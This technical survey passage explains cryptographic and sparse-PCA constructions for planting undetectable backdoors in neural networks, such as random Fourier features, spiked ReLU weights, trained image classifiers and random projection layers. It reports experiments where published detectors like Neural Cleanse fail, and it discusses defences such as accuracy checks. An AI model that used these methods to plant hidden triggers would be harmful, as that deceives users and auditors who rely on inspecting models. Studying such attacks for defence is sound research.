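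The rest of the construction can be done without knowing the secret. Anyone can place the $k$ coordinates of each vector at random positions among $d$, fill the other positions with fresh Gaussian numbers, and run the training. An auditor who could distinguish the finished networks could therefore distinguish pancakes from Gaussian vectors with the same advantage.

The key is hidden only computationally, whereas "Backdoors in a random projection layer" describes a statistically hidden one. Anyone who guesses the key can confirm the guess at once. If $t=0.001$, an honest unit has an inner product within $t$ of a half-integer with probability about 1/500, so the chance that 1,200 honest units all do is below $10^{-3000}$.

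A common way to audit weights is *spectral*. The auditor computes the covariance of the vectors $g_i$ and looks for directions in which they vary unusually. Gaussian pancakes have no such direction. The slabs are evenly spaced along the key, and the number of vectors in each follows a bell curve, so the variance in that direction is almost exactly that of an ordinary Gaussian. For $k=10$, the relative difference is below $10^{-300}$. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier lower bounds for closely related problems, which suggest that spectral tests, statistical-query algorithms and low-degree polynomial tests all fail here.

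However, a small trigger requires a very large input. The lattice problem has dimension $k$, not $d$, and practical lattice cryptography uses dimensions of several hundred or more. Even $k=256$ would require over four billion inputs if the key may touch only $d^{1/4}$ of them, or 65,536 if it may touch $\sqrt d$.

### An implementation, and what the key is worth

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) built the backdoor with ordinary scientific software. The main experiment used 64 inputs, 1,200 hidden units and a key with 10 nonzero entries. The backdoored classifier was correct on 68.8% of clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for one without the backdoor.

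Adding the key flipped only 86.9% of the answers when the tolerance was $t=0.1$, because the error bound $2\pi t\sqrt m$ was then about 22, too large to guarantee much. With $t=0.001$, the bound is about 0.2, and the key flipped at least 99.8% of the answers. Collins and colleagues also tried ten settings at this tolerance, with up to 128 inputs and 40 key entries, and the key flipped at least 99.9% of the answers in all of them.

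Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, found no significant difference between backdoored and honest models. This is weak evidence of undetectability. The tests on the weights checked whether the entries looked Gaussian and whether the covariance had outliers, and Gaussian pancakes match ordinary Gaussian vectors in both respects by design. None of the tests searched for half-integers along an unknown direction. Collins and colleagues say they chose the sizes for convenience and don't claim that CLWE is hard at them.

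The key may also give its owner little advantage over others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that someone without the key can efficiently outperform its owner.

The cosine features suggest one way to do this. If an outsider shifts an input by a distance $r$ in a random direction, the average correlation between the old and new features is $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$. At $r=0.5$ this is below 1%, so the classifier's new answer is close to a coin flip. An outsider who can run the classifier should therefore be able to change an answer after about two random tries. The shift would be much smaller than that of the key in the main experiment, which has length $2\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3.

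The measurements support this. Collins and colleagues also tried a random fake key, which flipped 48.9% of the answers. They interpret this result as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the real key, but it also means that arbitrary shifts of that size change the answer about half the time.

A particular classifier may have natural adversarial examples much closer than about $\sqrt d$, the distance at which geometry makes them hard to avoid for any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues had treated that distance as the minimum for such examples when they argued that the key's shift is far smaller. The key still has one advantage, because the same fixed shift works on nearly every input without any access to the classifier. The objection doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, but it shows that a backdoor's usefulness needs a separate proof.

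### A spike in the weights of a ReLU network

The other construction uses a hidden layer of ReLU units. The honest procedure draws $m$ weight vectors $g_i$ from the standard Gaussian distribution $\mathcal N(0,I_d)$ and averages $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)$ over the units. It answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold fitted to the data. The adversary instead draws the weights from

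$$\mathcal N(0,\;I_d+\theta vv^\top),$$

where $v$ is a secret unit vector with $k$ nonzero entries. This distribution has a *spiked covariance*, with variance $1+\theta$ along $v$ and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. Deciding whether a set of vectors has such a spike, without knowing $v$, is the detection version of *sparse PCA*. (PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which data vary most.)

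To activate the backdoor, the adversary adds $\lambda v$ to the input. If $x$ has length 1 and is nearly at right angles to $v$, the variance of $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ across units rises from about 1 to about $1+\lambda^2(1+\theta)$. The average ReLU output is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$. With $\lambda=2$ and $\theta=1$, the average output rises from 0.40 to 1.20, enough to turn a "no" into a "yes".

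Most of this increase doesn't require the key. The average output grows with the length of the input, so a shift of length 2 in almost any other direction raises the average to 0.89. A shift of length 2.83 without the key has the same effect as one of length 2 with it. The honest network is also limited, because the same formula gives an average close to 0.40 for every input of length 1. Goldwasser and colleagues present this construction as an illustration and did not try to optimise it.

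The evidence that the spike is hard to find comes from the *planted clique* problem. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to one another. In a random graph with 10,000 nodes, where each pair is connected with probability 1/2, the largest clique will probably have about 21 members. Connecting 30 randomly chosen nodes to one another plants a clique of a size that would almost never occur by chance, so an unlimited search would reveal the change. But nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that reliably detects planted cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes, here 100. Researchers have shown how to translate graphs into sparse PCA problems, so an efficient test for the spike would also detect planted cliques.

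This gives a weaker guarantee than CLWE. Counting edges distinguishes the two kinds of graph in this example with an advantage of about 0.02, and that advantage shrinks only polynomially as the graphs grow. The auditor's advantage therefore tends to zero but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* acknowledges.

The spike also has to be small, because an auditor can measure each coordinate's variance across the units. If the key's nonzero entries are equally large, the coordinates they occupy have variance $1+\theta/k$. With $d=m=10{,}000$, $k=10$ and $\theta=1$, ten coordinates have variance 1.1. The standard error of each variance estimate is about 0.014, so these coordinates are about seven standard errors above 1, while the largest chance deviation among 10,000 coordinates is around four.

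The lemma that Goldwasser and colleagues cite requires only that $\theta$ stay below some constant when $m$ is proportional to $d$, which seems too loose given this example. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* more strictly requires $\theta$ to be far below $k\sqrt{\log d/m}$, which is 0.30 here. A spike that small adds very little power. With $\theta=0.1$, an outsider can match the key with a shift only 5% longer.

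### Adding the spike to a trained classifier

Both constructions leave the random layer untrained, but in practice developers usually train every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, from May 2026, adapts the sparse PCA argument to already-trained image classifiers. The attack modifies the fully connected layers, which turn an image's features into a class. It leaves the *encoder*, the main part of the network that turns the image into a list of those features, unchanged.

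Let $w$ be one column of trained weights, which controls a single unit in the next layer. The theorem compares two altered versions of it:

$$w+\eta \quad\text{(reference)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w+\eta+\xi s \quad\text{(backdoored)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate, $s$ is a secret sparse direction shared by the altered columns of the layer, and $\xi$ is a Gaussian coefficient with variance $\sigma^2$. Subtracting $w$ and dividing by $\tau$ leaves standard Gaussian vectors in the reference model and vectors with a spike of strength $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$ in the backdoored model. An auditor who could tell the two models apart would therefore solve sparse PCA, and knowing $w$ would not help. By the theorem, every efficient auditor's advantage tends to zero as the layers grow wider, if the number of layers is fixed and $\theta$ satisfies the stricter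 condition above, with the number of altered columns in place of $m$.

The trigger is a faint pattern, the same for every image, that shifts the encoder's output along $s$. The altered columns amplify this shift and pass it on to the attacker's target class.

The experiments covered nine configurations, each with ten random seeds. They used a small convolutional network, the larger ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT). The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Trigger success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

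| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, reference | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success, reference | Trigger success, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 80.0% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 18.8% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 90.9% | 85.2% | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 80.4% |
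| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | Convolutional | 88.6% | 80.8% | 12.4% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which success was above 93% for all three networks. On the traffic signs, success varied greatly between seeds, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points.

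### Three detectors and a plain accuracy check

The experiments also tested three published detectors. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change to the input that sends every image to one class, FeatureRE runs a similar search on the network's internal features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. A detector's advantage is the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of reference models it flagged. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 across all three.

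Pure guessing would not score zero on this measure, because it averages absolute differences over small samples. With ten models on each side, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would score about 0.16. Adding up the nine configurations is more informative:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Reference models flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
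| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were useless here, while UNICORN may have a small real advantage.

Simply checking a model's accuracy seems to work better than UNICORN. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the reference models averaged 94.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, an auditor who rejects every model below 93% would reject about nine in ten backdoored models and almost no reference models. This test's advantage is about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for UNICORN in the same configuration. The auditor must know what accuracy to expect, but under the paper's threat model the auditor has the data distribution, and typical results for a well-known architecture are easy to find.

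Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so the theorem implies that this gap disappears as layers become very wide. At the sizes tested, the gap was 5.7 to 9.1 points for the convolutional networks and ResNet-18. Only the ViT models, with gaps of 0.2 to 1.4 points, come close to what the theorem describes. The experiments also set $k$ to about $\sqrt d$, which is at the edge of the range where researchers conjecture that sparse PCA is hard.

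### A reference model that nobody releases

A backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest procedure (see "Backdoors locked with a secret key"). Here, that procedure is to train a classifier and then add Gaussian noise to some of its weights. Honest developers don't normally add such noise before releasing a model.

The paper's defence is that the noise barely affects the classifier's behaviour. The original and reference models gave the same prediction on 97.17 to 99.97% of inputs, depending on the configuration. The paper argues that a sound detector must therefore accept the reference model, and that any detector that flags the backdoored model will flag the reference model about as often.

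This is a good argument against detectors that must accept every harmless model. But a model repository can adopt a stricter rule. If honest developers don't add noise to their models, the repository can reject every model with added noise with little inconvenience to them, just as a buyer can refuse obfuscated models. The theorem doesn't establish whether an auditor can detect the noise, because it compares two models that both contain noise. If the attacker started from a public model, the auditor can subtract the public weights from the delivered ones to see which columns have changed.

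### Directions the network already has

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) also object that the noisy reference is not a natural distribution of weights. Their own attack adds no noise and starts from a direction in the network's internal activations that already separates two classes, such as deer and horses. The attack strengthens the weights along a sparse version of this direction in a single layer, then merges that layer into the output layer. Adding a pattern to a picture of a deer moves its activations along the direction until the network classifies it as a horse.

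Eggen and colleagues prove that this change would produce exactly a spiked covariance if the layer's original weights were independent Gaussian numbers. But trained weights aren't independent, and the direction isn't random, so the sparse PCA proof doesn't carry over. They only conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test can distinguish the weights from those of a clean model. They state under their limitations that they have no proof of white-box undetectability, although in their conclusion they describe the work as "providing a formal guarantee".

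Sparse PCA is hard mainly because the auditor doesn't know the direction. The conjecture can't rely on this because, as Eggen and colleagues concede, an auditor can estimate the direction. Ten classes form only 45 pairs, so an auditor with some labelled images could compute a candidate direction for each pair and measure the weights along it. The spike would then stay hidden only if trained networks naturally vary a lot along such directions. Anyone with a few honest models of the same type could measure this variation, but the threat model assumes that the auditor can't train any.

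The measurements cover 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, using ResNet-18 and ViT on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. Triggers succeeded on 85 to 100% of images in the backdoored networks. The same triggers succeeded on 0 to 96% in the clean networks, so the benefit of changing the weights varied widely. With ViT, success rose from 0% to 89% for one pair of blood cell types, but only from 96% to 100% for one pair of tissue types.

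Accuracy fell by at most 3 points for ViT but by up to 9 for ResNet-18, so an accuracy check might again reveal some of these backdoors. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 16. This shows that one existing detector fails, but it provides little support for the conjecture about all practical tests.

### What audits of the weights can still find

How well a spectral audit works depends on whether the layer is random or trained. For a random layer, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the spectrum of untampered weights. The eigenvalues of the covariance of $m$ Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions lie roughly between $(1-\sqrt{d/m})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/m})^2$, or between 0 and 4 when $m=d$. A spike of strength $\theta$ produces an outlier only if $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/m}$, so at $m=d$ even a direction with almost twice the normal variance would go undetected. An ordinary spectral audit can therefore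 catch an attacker who makes the spike too strong, but a normal spectrum doesn't show that the layer is clean.

Outliers are expected in a trained layer because training itself creates strong directions. Eggen and colleagues point out that no general method can tell these outliers from a planted spike. An auditor who flags every outlier will therefore flag many networks that have no backdoor.

The evidence against weight audits is also much weaker for trained networks than for random layers. For Random Fourier Features, a successful audit would solve a lattice problem. For ordinary trained networks, the only general evidence is that particular detectors failed, and a better one may succeed. Nobody has proved that a key planted in the initial weights survives ordinary training of every layer, which Goldwasser and colleagues leave as an open problem. ("Guaranteeing honest randomness, and removing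 a backdoor without finding it" covers the effect of fine-tuning.)

If a network keeps a random layer, an auditor gains more from checking how the trainer generated it than from inspecting its weights. The client could demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data, but the adversary in these constructions could supply a valid proof for a backdoored network. The proof excludes the backdoor only if it also covers how the trainer generated the random numbers.

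## Backdoors in a random projection layer

The cosine-feature backdoor is safe only from auditors with limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa described a backdoor without this weakness in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They plant a secret vector in a layer that would contain huge numbers of similar vectors anyway, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish a layer with a planted vector from one without. They also prove that the key lets its owner do something nobody else can do efficiently, which isn't true of the cosine construction.

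### Which networks the theorem covers

The network has the form $M(x)=g(Ax)$ and must meet three conditions:

- The first layer $A$ is an $m\times n$ matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with $m<n$. It is *compressing*, because it turns $n$ inputs into fewer outputs, and *frozen*, because training never changes it.
- The rest of the network, $g$, is *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. For some positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, all $u$ and $v$ satisfy $\alpha\|u-v\|\le\|g(u)-g(v)\|\le\beta\|u-v\|$. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is the *distortion*.
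- The inputs are vectors of integers between $-B$ and $B$, for some fixed $B$.

Random projections like $A$ are a standard way to compress data. A 1984 lemma of Johnson and Lindenstrauss shows that a random projection approximately preserves the lengths of all vectors in a fixed set, up to scaling, if $m$ is large enough compared with the logarithm of the set's size.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa argue that the conditions are reasonable by pointing to random-feature methods, to research on networks that limit how much they stretch distances, and to images, whose pixel values are integers from 0 to 255. They don't estimate how many deployed models meet all three conditions, and probably few do. Developers usually train the first layer instead of leaving it random. Ordinary ReLUs have no positive $\alpha$, so the theorem uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope instead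 of replacing them with 0. Later layers also can't compress their input, because they would then map some directions to zero, and this rules out a typical classifier that ends in ten outputs. The best fit is an *embedding* model, which turns each input into a list of numbers so that other programs can compare inputs by distance.

### Colliding inputs

Unlike the backdoors in the earlier sections, which use a small change in the input to cause a large change in the output, this one uses a large change in the input that barely affects the output. Such a change is called an *invariance-based adversarial example*. Two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ form a *$\delta$-colliding pair* if $\|M(x')-M(x)\|\le\delta$.

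The key is a vector $z$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, chosen so that $Az$ is extremely close to zero. The owner adds $z$ to any input $x$, and because $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$, the layer's output barely changes. Suppose $A$ has a single row, $(1.2,\ 0.7,\ -0.4,\ 0.08)$. The key $(+1,-1,+1,-1)$ changes the output by $1.2-0.7-0.4-0.08=0.02$, whereas random signs would typically change it by about 1.5.

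Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa warn that colliding inputs could cause false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems. But the owner can't make two arbitrary images collide, because colliding images must differ by $z$ or a multiple of it. Adding $z$ changes every pixel by one brightness level out of 256, which nobody would notice and most users would want a model to ignore. A larger multiple adds visible noise. It is an open question whether a trainer could hide a more useful kind of control in the same way.

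### Honest matrices contain such vectors too

For a fixed $z$ and an honest $A$, each entry of $Az$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt n$. It is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in absolute value with probability about $0.8\kappa$, if $\kappa$ is small. There are $2^n$ sign vectors and $m$ rows, so the expected number of sign vectors for which every entry is this small is about

$$2^n(0.8\,\kappa)^m.$$

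This number is large if $\kappa$ is a little above $2^{-n/m}$. With $n=10{,}000$, $m=100$ and $\kappa=2.5\cdot2^{-100}$, an honestly sampled matrix has about $10^{30}$ such vectors on average.

To plant a backdoor, the adversary chooses $z$ at random and draws each row of the projection matrix from the Gaussian distribution conditioned on its inner product with $z$ being at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in absolute value. This takes little computation, because a Gaussian vector whose inner product with $z$ is fixed is still Gaussian in the directions orthogonal to $z$. Training then proceeds as usual.

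The result is not exactly an honest matrix. Let $N(A)$ be the number of sign vectors that meet the condition for $A$. A matrix with twice the average number has twice as many chances to be drawn, so planting multiplies the honest probability density of each matrix by $N(A)/\mathbb{E}[N]$. The statistical distance is therefore

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}-1\right|\le\frac12\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2}-1},$$

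which is small if honest matrices all contain nearly the same number of such vectors. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that they do. Two sign vectors that overlap give correlated outputs, so if $A$ nearly cancels one, it is more likely to nearly cancel the other. Most pairs are almost at right angles and barely correlated, but there are so many of them that they cause most of the variation. The quantity under the root is of order $m/n$ up to a logarithmic factor, so the distance is about $\sqrt{m/n}$.

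An auditor with unlimited time could list all $10^{30}$ vectors in the example, but the list would be about as long for an honestly sampled matrix. If the matrix is planted, each vector on the list is equally likely to be the key, so the auditor can't tell from the list which one the trainer chose.

### Small but not negligible

With $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1. This ignores constants, and a simple test suggests that the actual distance is smaller. Planting removes nearly all of each row's component along $z$, so the sum of the squared weights averages 999,900 instead of 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. An auditor who checks only this sum has an advantage of about 0.03, by a normal approximation. The leading term of the bound above limits the advantage of any test to about 0.035.

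With this test, an auditor who initially gives a backdoor a 50% chance would guess correctly about 51.5% of the time. However, the advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only polynomially as $n$ grows. If $m$ stays at 100, reducing $\sqrt{m/n}$ to one in a million would take $10^{14}$ inputs. An auditor who received about 2,200 models from one trainer, either all honest or all backdoored with separate keys, could combine the evidence and be wrong only 5% of the time.

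### What the key is worth

Suppose a backdoor's owner can find, for any input, a partner whose output is within $\delta_0$ of that input's output, while no efficient outsider can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are within $\delta_1$ of each other, except with negligible probability. The backdoor's *strength* is $\delta_1/\delta_0$, and the key is useful only if this ratio is above 1.

With the key, the output of $A$ changes by at most about $\sqrt{nm}\,2^{-n/m}$, and $g$ stretches this by at most $\beta$. An outsider who finds a pair within $\delta$ has also found a nonzero integer vector, the difference of the two inputs, that $A$ shrinks to length $\delta/\alpha$ or less. Under the lattice assumption explained below, this is infeasible if $\delta/\alpha$ is slightly below 1. Up to minor factors, the strength is therefore at least

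$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\cdot(\beta/\alpha)}.$$

The lattice assumption applies to honest matrices, but the outsider is given a planted one. If the proof showed only that the two distributions were within a statistical distance of 0.1, an outsider could still succeed on 10% of planted matrices while always failing on honest ones. The proof rules this out by using the Rényi divergence, a stricter measure of closeness. Any method that succeeds on planted matrices with probability $p$ must also succeed on honest ones with probability close to $p^2$ or more.

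In the example, $2^{n/m}$ is about $1.3\times10^{30}$ and $\sqrt{nm}$ is 1,000, so with a distortion of 1 the strength is about $10^{27}$. Achieving this strength requires extremely precise arithmetic. Each entry of $Az$ should be around $10^{-28}$, but rounding the weights to the usual 32-bit format would add an error of a few millionths to each entry.

Real distortion reduces the strength further. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa illustrate their theorem with $m=\sqrt n$ and a depth of $n^{1/4}$, which for $n=10{,}000$ means $m=100$ and ten layers. They allow leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.01, PyTorch's default. Ten layers of these can contribute a distortion of $100^{10}=10^{20}$, which leaves a guaranteed strength of about $10^7$. The nine later weight matrices may add more distortion. The guarantee disappears if each stretches some directions about six times as much as others, and the corollary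 allows a factor of up to 79. The corollary guarantees exponential strength only asymptotically. With a million inputs and the worst distortion allowed, the same formula gives a strength of more than $10^{80}$. These are worst-case bounds, so finding collisions in a particular network may be harder than they suggest.

### Why others should fail to find collisions

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma covers only vectors chosen independently of the matrix $A$. Someone who knows $A$ can find a nonzero real solution to $Ax=0$ with elementary algebra. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the entries of $x$ must be integers between $-B$ and $B$. Rounding a real solution to integers then leaves an error in $Ax$.

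The measure of success is $\kappa=\|Ax\|/(\|x\|\sqrt m)$, where smaller is better and a vector chosen in advance gives about 1. Vectors with $\kappa$ around $(2B+1)^{-n/m}$ exist, but the best efficient algorithms reach only about $\sqrt{m/n}/B$, up to logarithmic factors. For $B=1$ and the example's sizes, these values are $2\times10^{-48}$ and 0.1, respectively.

One of their algorithms, Cool, shows where the limit on efficient algorithms comes from. For $B=1$, it goes through the columns of $A$ and adds or subtracts each one, whichever keeps the running total shorter. If the total has length $R$, the new column adds about $m$ to its squared length, while choosing the better sign subtracts about $1.6R$. The two effects cancel when $R\approx0.63m$, however many columns follow. In the example, the total settles at a length of about 63, compared with 1,000 for random signs. Bogdanov and colleagues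 conjecture that no algorithm that must fix each entry before seeing the next column can do substantially better, and they prove a similar limit for such algorithms when the output's length is predictable.

The evidence for algorithms in general comes from lattices. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that an efficient algorithm that did much better than $\sqrt{m/n}$ on random matrices would also find fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. Their reduction starts with any lattice in $m$ dimensions and draws $n$ Gaussian vectors, spread so widely that their positions within the lattice's cells look uniform. These positions form a random matrix that contains almost no information about the lattice. If the algorithm finds signs that nearly cancel the matrix's columns, the same signs combine the Gaussian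 vectors into a point very near a lattice point. That lattice point is closer to the origin than the vectors that initially described the lattice. Repeating the process gives shorter and shorter vectors.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the result to larger integers with a short reduction from continuous learning with errors, the problem behind the cosine features. In matrix form, the structured numbers in that problem are $b=s^\top A+e \bmod 1$. For an integer vector $x$,

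$$b^\top x=s^\top(Ax)+e^\top x \bmod 1.$$

If $Ax$ is short enough, this is close to zero for the structured numbers and uniform for the random ones, so anyone who could find such an $x$ could tell them apart.

The strength of this evidence for a particular network depends on the network's size. The lattice has only $m$ dimensions, and the example's $m = 100$ is too small for practical lattice cryptography. If lattice problems in 100 dimensions can be solved in practice, finding collisions might still be hard, but the reduction would give no reason to think so. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's proof also doesn't cover matrices whose ratio $n/m$ stays fixed as they grow, a case they leave open.

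Outsiders may also find pairs that are close enough for practical purposes. On 8-bit images, where $B$ can be around 127, the known algorithms reach a $\kappa$ of roughly 0.001 in the example. A program that only checks whether two embeddings are close might accept such a pair as readily as the owner's, even though the owner's is far stronger.

Even an honestly sampled random projection maps about $10^{30}$ sign vectors almost to zero, and if the hardness assumption holds for a layer of that size, nobody can feasibly find one. An auditor could then read every weight in a layer with no backdoor and still have no feasible way to find some of the network's collisions.

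### Tests on clothing images and small matrices

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The frozen first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a penalty during training limited how much the later layers distorted distances. A linear classifier on the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. To make room for an enlarged $z$ within the range of pixel values, they made the images greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

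Adding the enlarged key to a picture of an ankle boot moved the picture's embedding much less than replacing the picture with one of another ankle boot did. The key can shrink such distances between embeddings by orders of magnitude, depending on how much undetectability the trainer gives up.

The theorem guarantees very little at this size. With $m=256$ and $n=784$, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, and an auditor who adds up the squared weights gains an advantage of about 0.16. The strength formula gives about 0.02 even with a distortion of 1, so it guarantees nothing. The experiment shows that a network of this type can learn a simple task and that the key works, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa did not estimate the actual statistical distance.

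In a separate experiment, they tested whether algorithms could find or match a key planted with $\kappa=10^{-9}$ in a single layer with $n=100$ inputs. One algorithm picks the shortest column of $A$, which amounts to changing one input by 1. The other two are Cool and KernelRound, which rounds a random solution of $Ax=0$, each with the best of 100 runs:

| Outputs $m$ | Planted key | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
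|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The original table labels these values $\|Az\|$, but they are evidently scaled. The shortest of 100 columns with ten Gaussian entries should have length about 1.5, so the values fit $\|Az\|$ divided by $\sqrt n$ and by the vector's length. The key beat the best algorithm by a factor of 200 to 400 million.

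These keys are far too short to be statistically hidden. With $m=10$, the expected number of equally good sign vectors in an honest matrix is about $10^{-61}$, so an unlimited search would almost certainly expose the planted key. Ignoring constants, a key of the shortest length the theorem allows would beat Cool by factors of only about 170, 11 and 4 for the three sizes. The experiment therefore tests how hard collisions are to find, but not the statistical guarantee. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa think it plausible that no efficient test detects these shorter keys either, but they have no proof.

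They also tried LLL, an algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on matrices with up to 50 columns and 0.3 times as many rows. LLL failed to find the key whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$, or $10^{-5}$ for $m=15$. They expect rounding errors to make LLL fail beyond 50 columns. They did not report tests of BKZ, the other main method behind the best known lattice attacks. A standard test of whether each row looked Gaussian gave $p$-values above 0.1 for every row of a planted matrix with $m=30$, but that test doesn't check for a hidden direction across rows.

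### Proving who made the first layer

The same key can serve as evidence of who trained a model. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can check that the model gives nearly the same output on $z$ as on the all-zero input. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can produce a vector that passes this check, even with the full model. Unlike the signature watermark of Ngo and colleagues, this mark is not a separate program that a thief could delete. It identifies the model itself, whereas keyed marks in a model's output identify the text or images it produces (see "Weak, tampered and secretly keyed random number generators").

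Once the trainer has revealed $z$, anyone can repeat the proof. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa suggest a zero-knowledge proof instead, which would convince a verifier that the trainer knows a suitable vector without revealing it. They expect this proof to be practical because the check is simple, although zero-knowledge proofs are slow for general statements.

The guarantee applies only to the model as the trainer released it. In the example, adding random noise of size 0.001 to every first-layer weight would raise $\|Az\|$ from about $10^{-27}$ to about 1, which is roughly where the proof of security stops applying. The noise would probably have little effect on accuracy, so a thief with the weights could spoil the mark, or plant a new key in the altered copy and claim to be its author. The proof of authorship also identifies whoever generated the first layer, who may not have trained the rest.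 If a software library supplied the random matrix, the library's author could hold a valid key to a model that somebody else trained.

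## Recognising a trigger when it is used

The auditors discussed so far had to judge a model without knowing which inputs its attacker would use. A bank that checks each loan application as it arrives has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether that application is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study when a defender can recognise a trigger in this way against an attacker who may alter the model however they like.

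### The game

Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of functions from $n$-bit strings to 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to some size. The attacker knows the defender's method, and the game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ from the class and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class, which must satisfy
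$$f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*)\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon.$$
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$.

The defender can read the whole function and run it on further inputs from $\mathcal D$, then must accept or reject it. The defender wins by accepting $f$ or rejecting $f^*$, and also wins if the attacker's $f^*$ breaks the rules in step 3. The class is *$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$* if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

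A smaller $\varepsilon$ restricts the attacker, so rare triggers make this game easier for the defender, but they are the hardest to find in an audit that has no particular input to examine.

### Why the trigger has to be random

In a class of password checks, each function outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. The attacker must choose the original password before learning $x^*$. Unless $x^*$ is that password, the only way to change the output at $x^*$ is to make $x^*$ the new password. The defender then receives a password check and the one string that passes it. An unrelated random string would pass with probability $2^{-n}$, so a defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 wins almost every game.

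If the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing $x^*$, they could make $x^*$ its password and give $f^*$ a new random one, so the "backdoor" would remove the original password. With or without the backdoor, the defender would receive a check with a random password and, almost always, an unrelated random input, so no method could do better than guessing. An attacker who could choose $x^*$ freely could produce the same situation.

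Without a restriction, either function could equally well be the original. Choosing the trigger $x^*$ at random distinguishes them. The attacker chose $f$ without knowing $x^*$, so $x^*$ is an ordinary input for $f$, but they chose $f^*$ to misbehave on $x^*$.

### The VC dimension sets the limit

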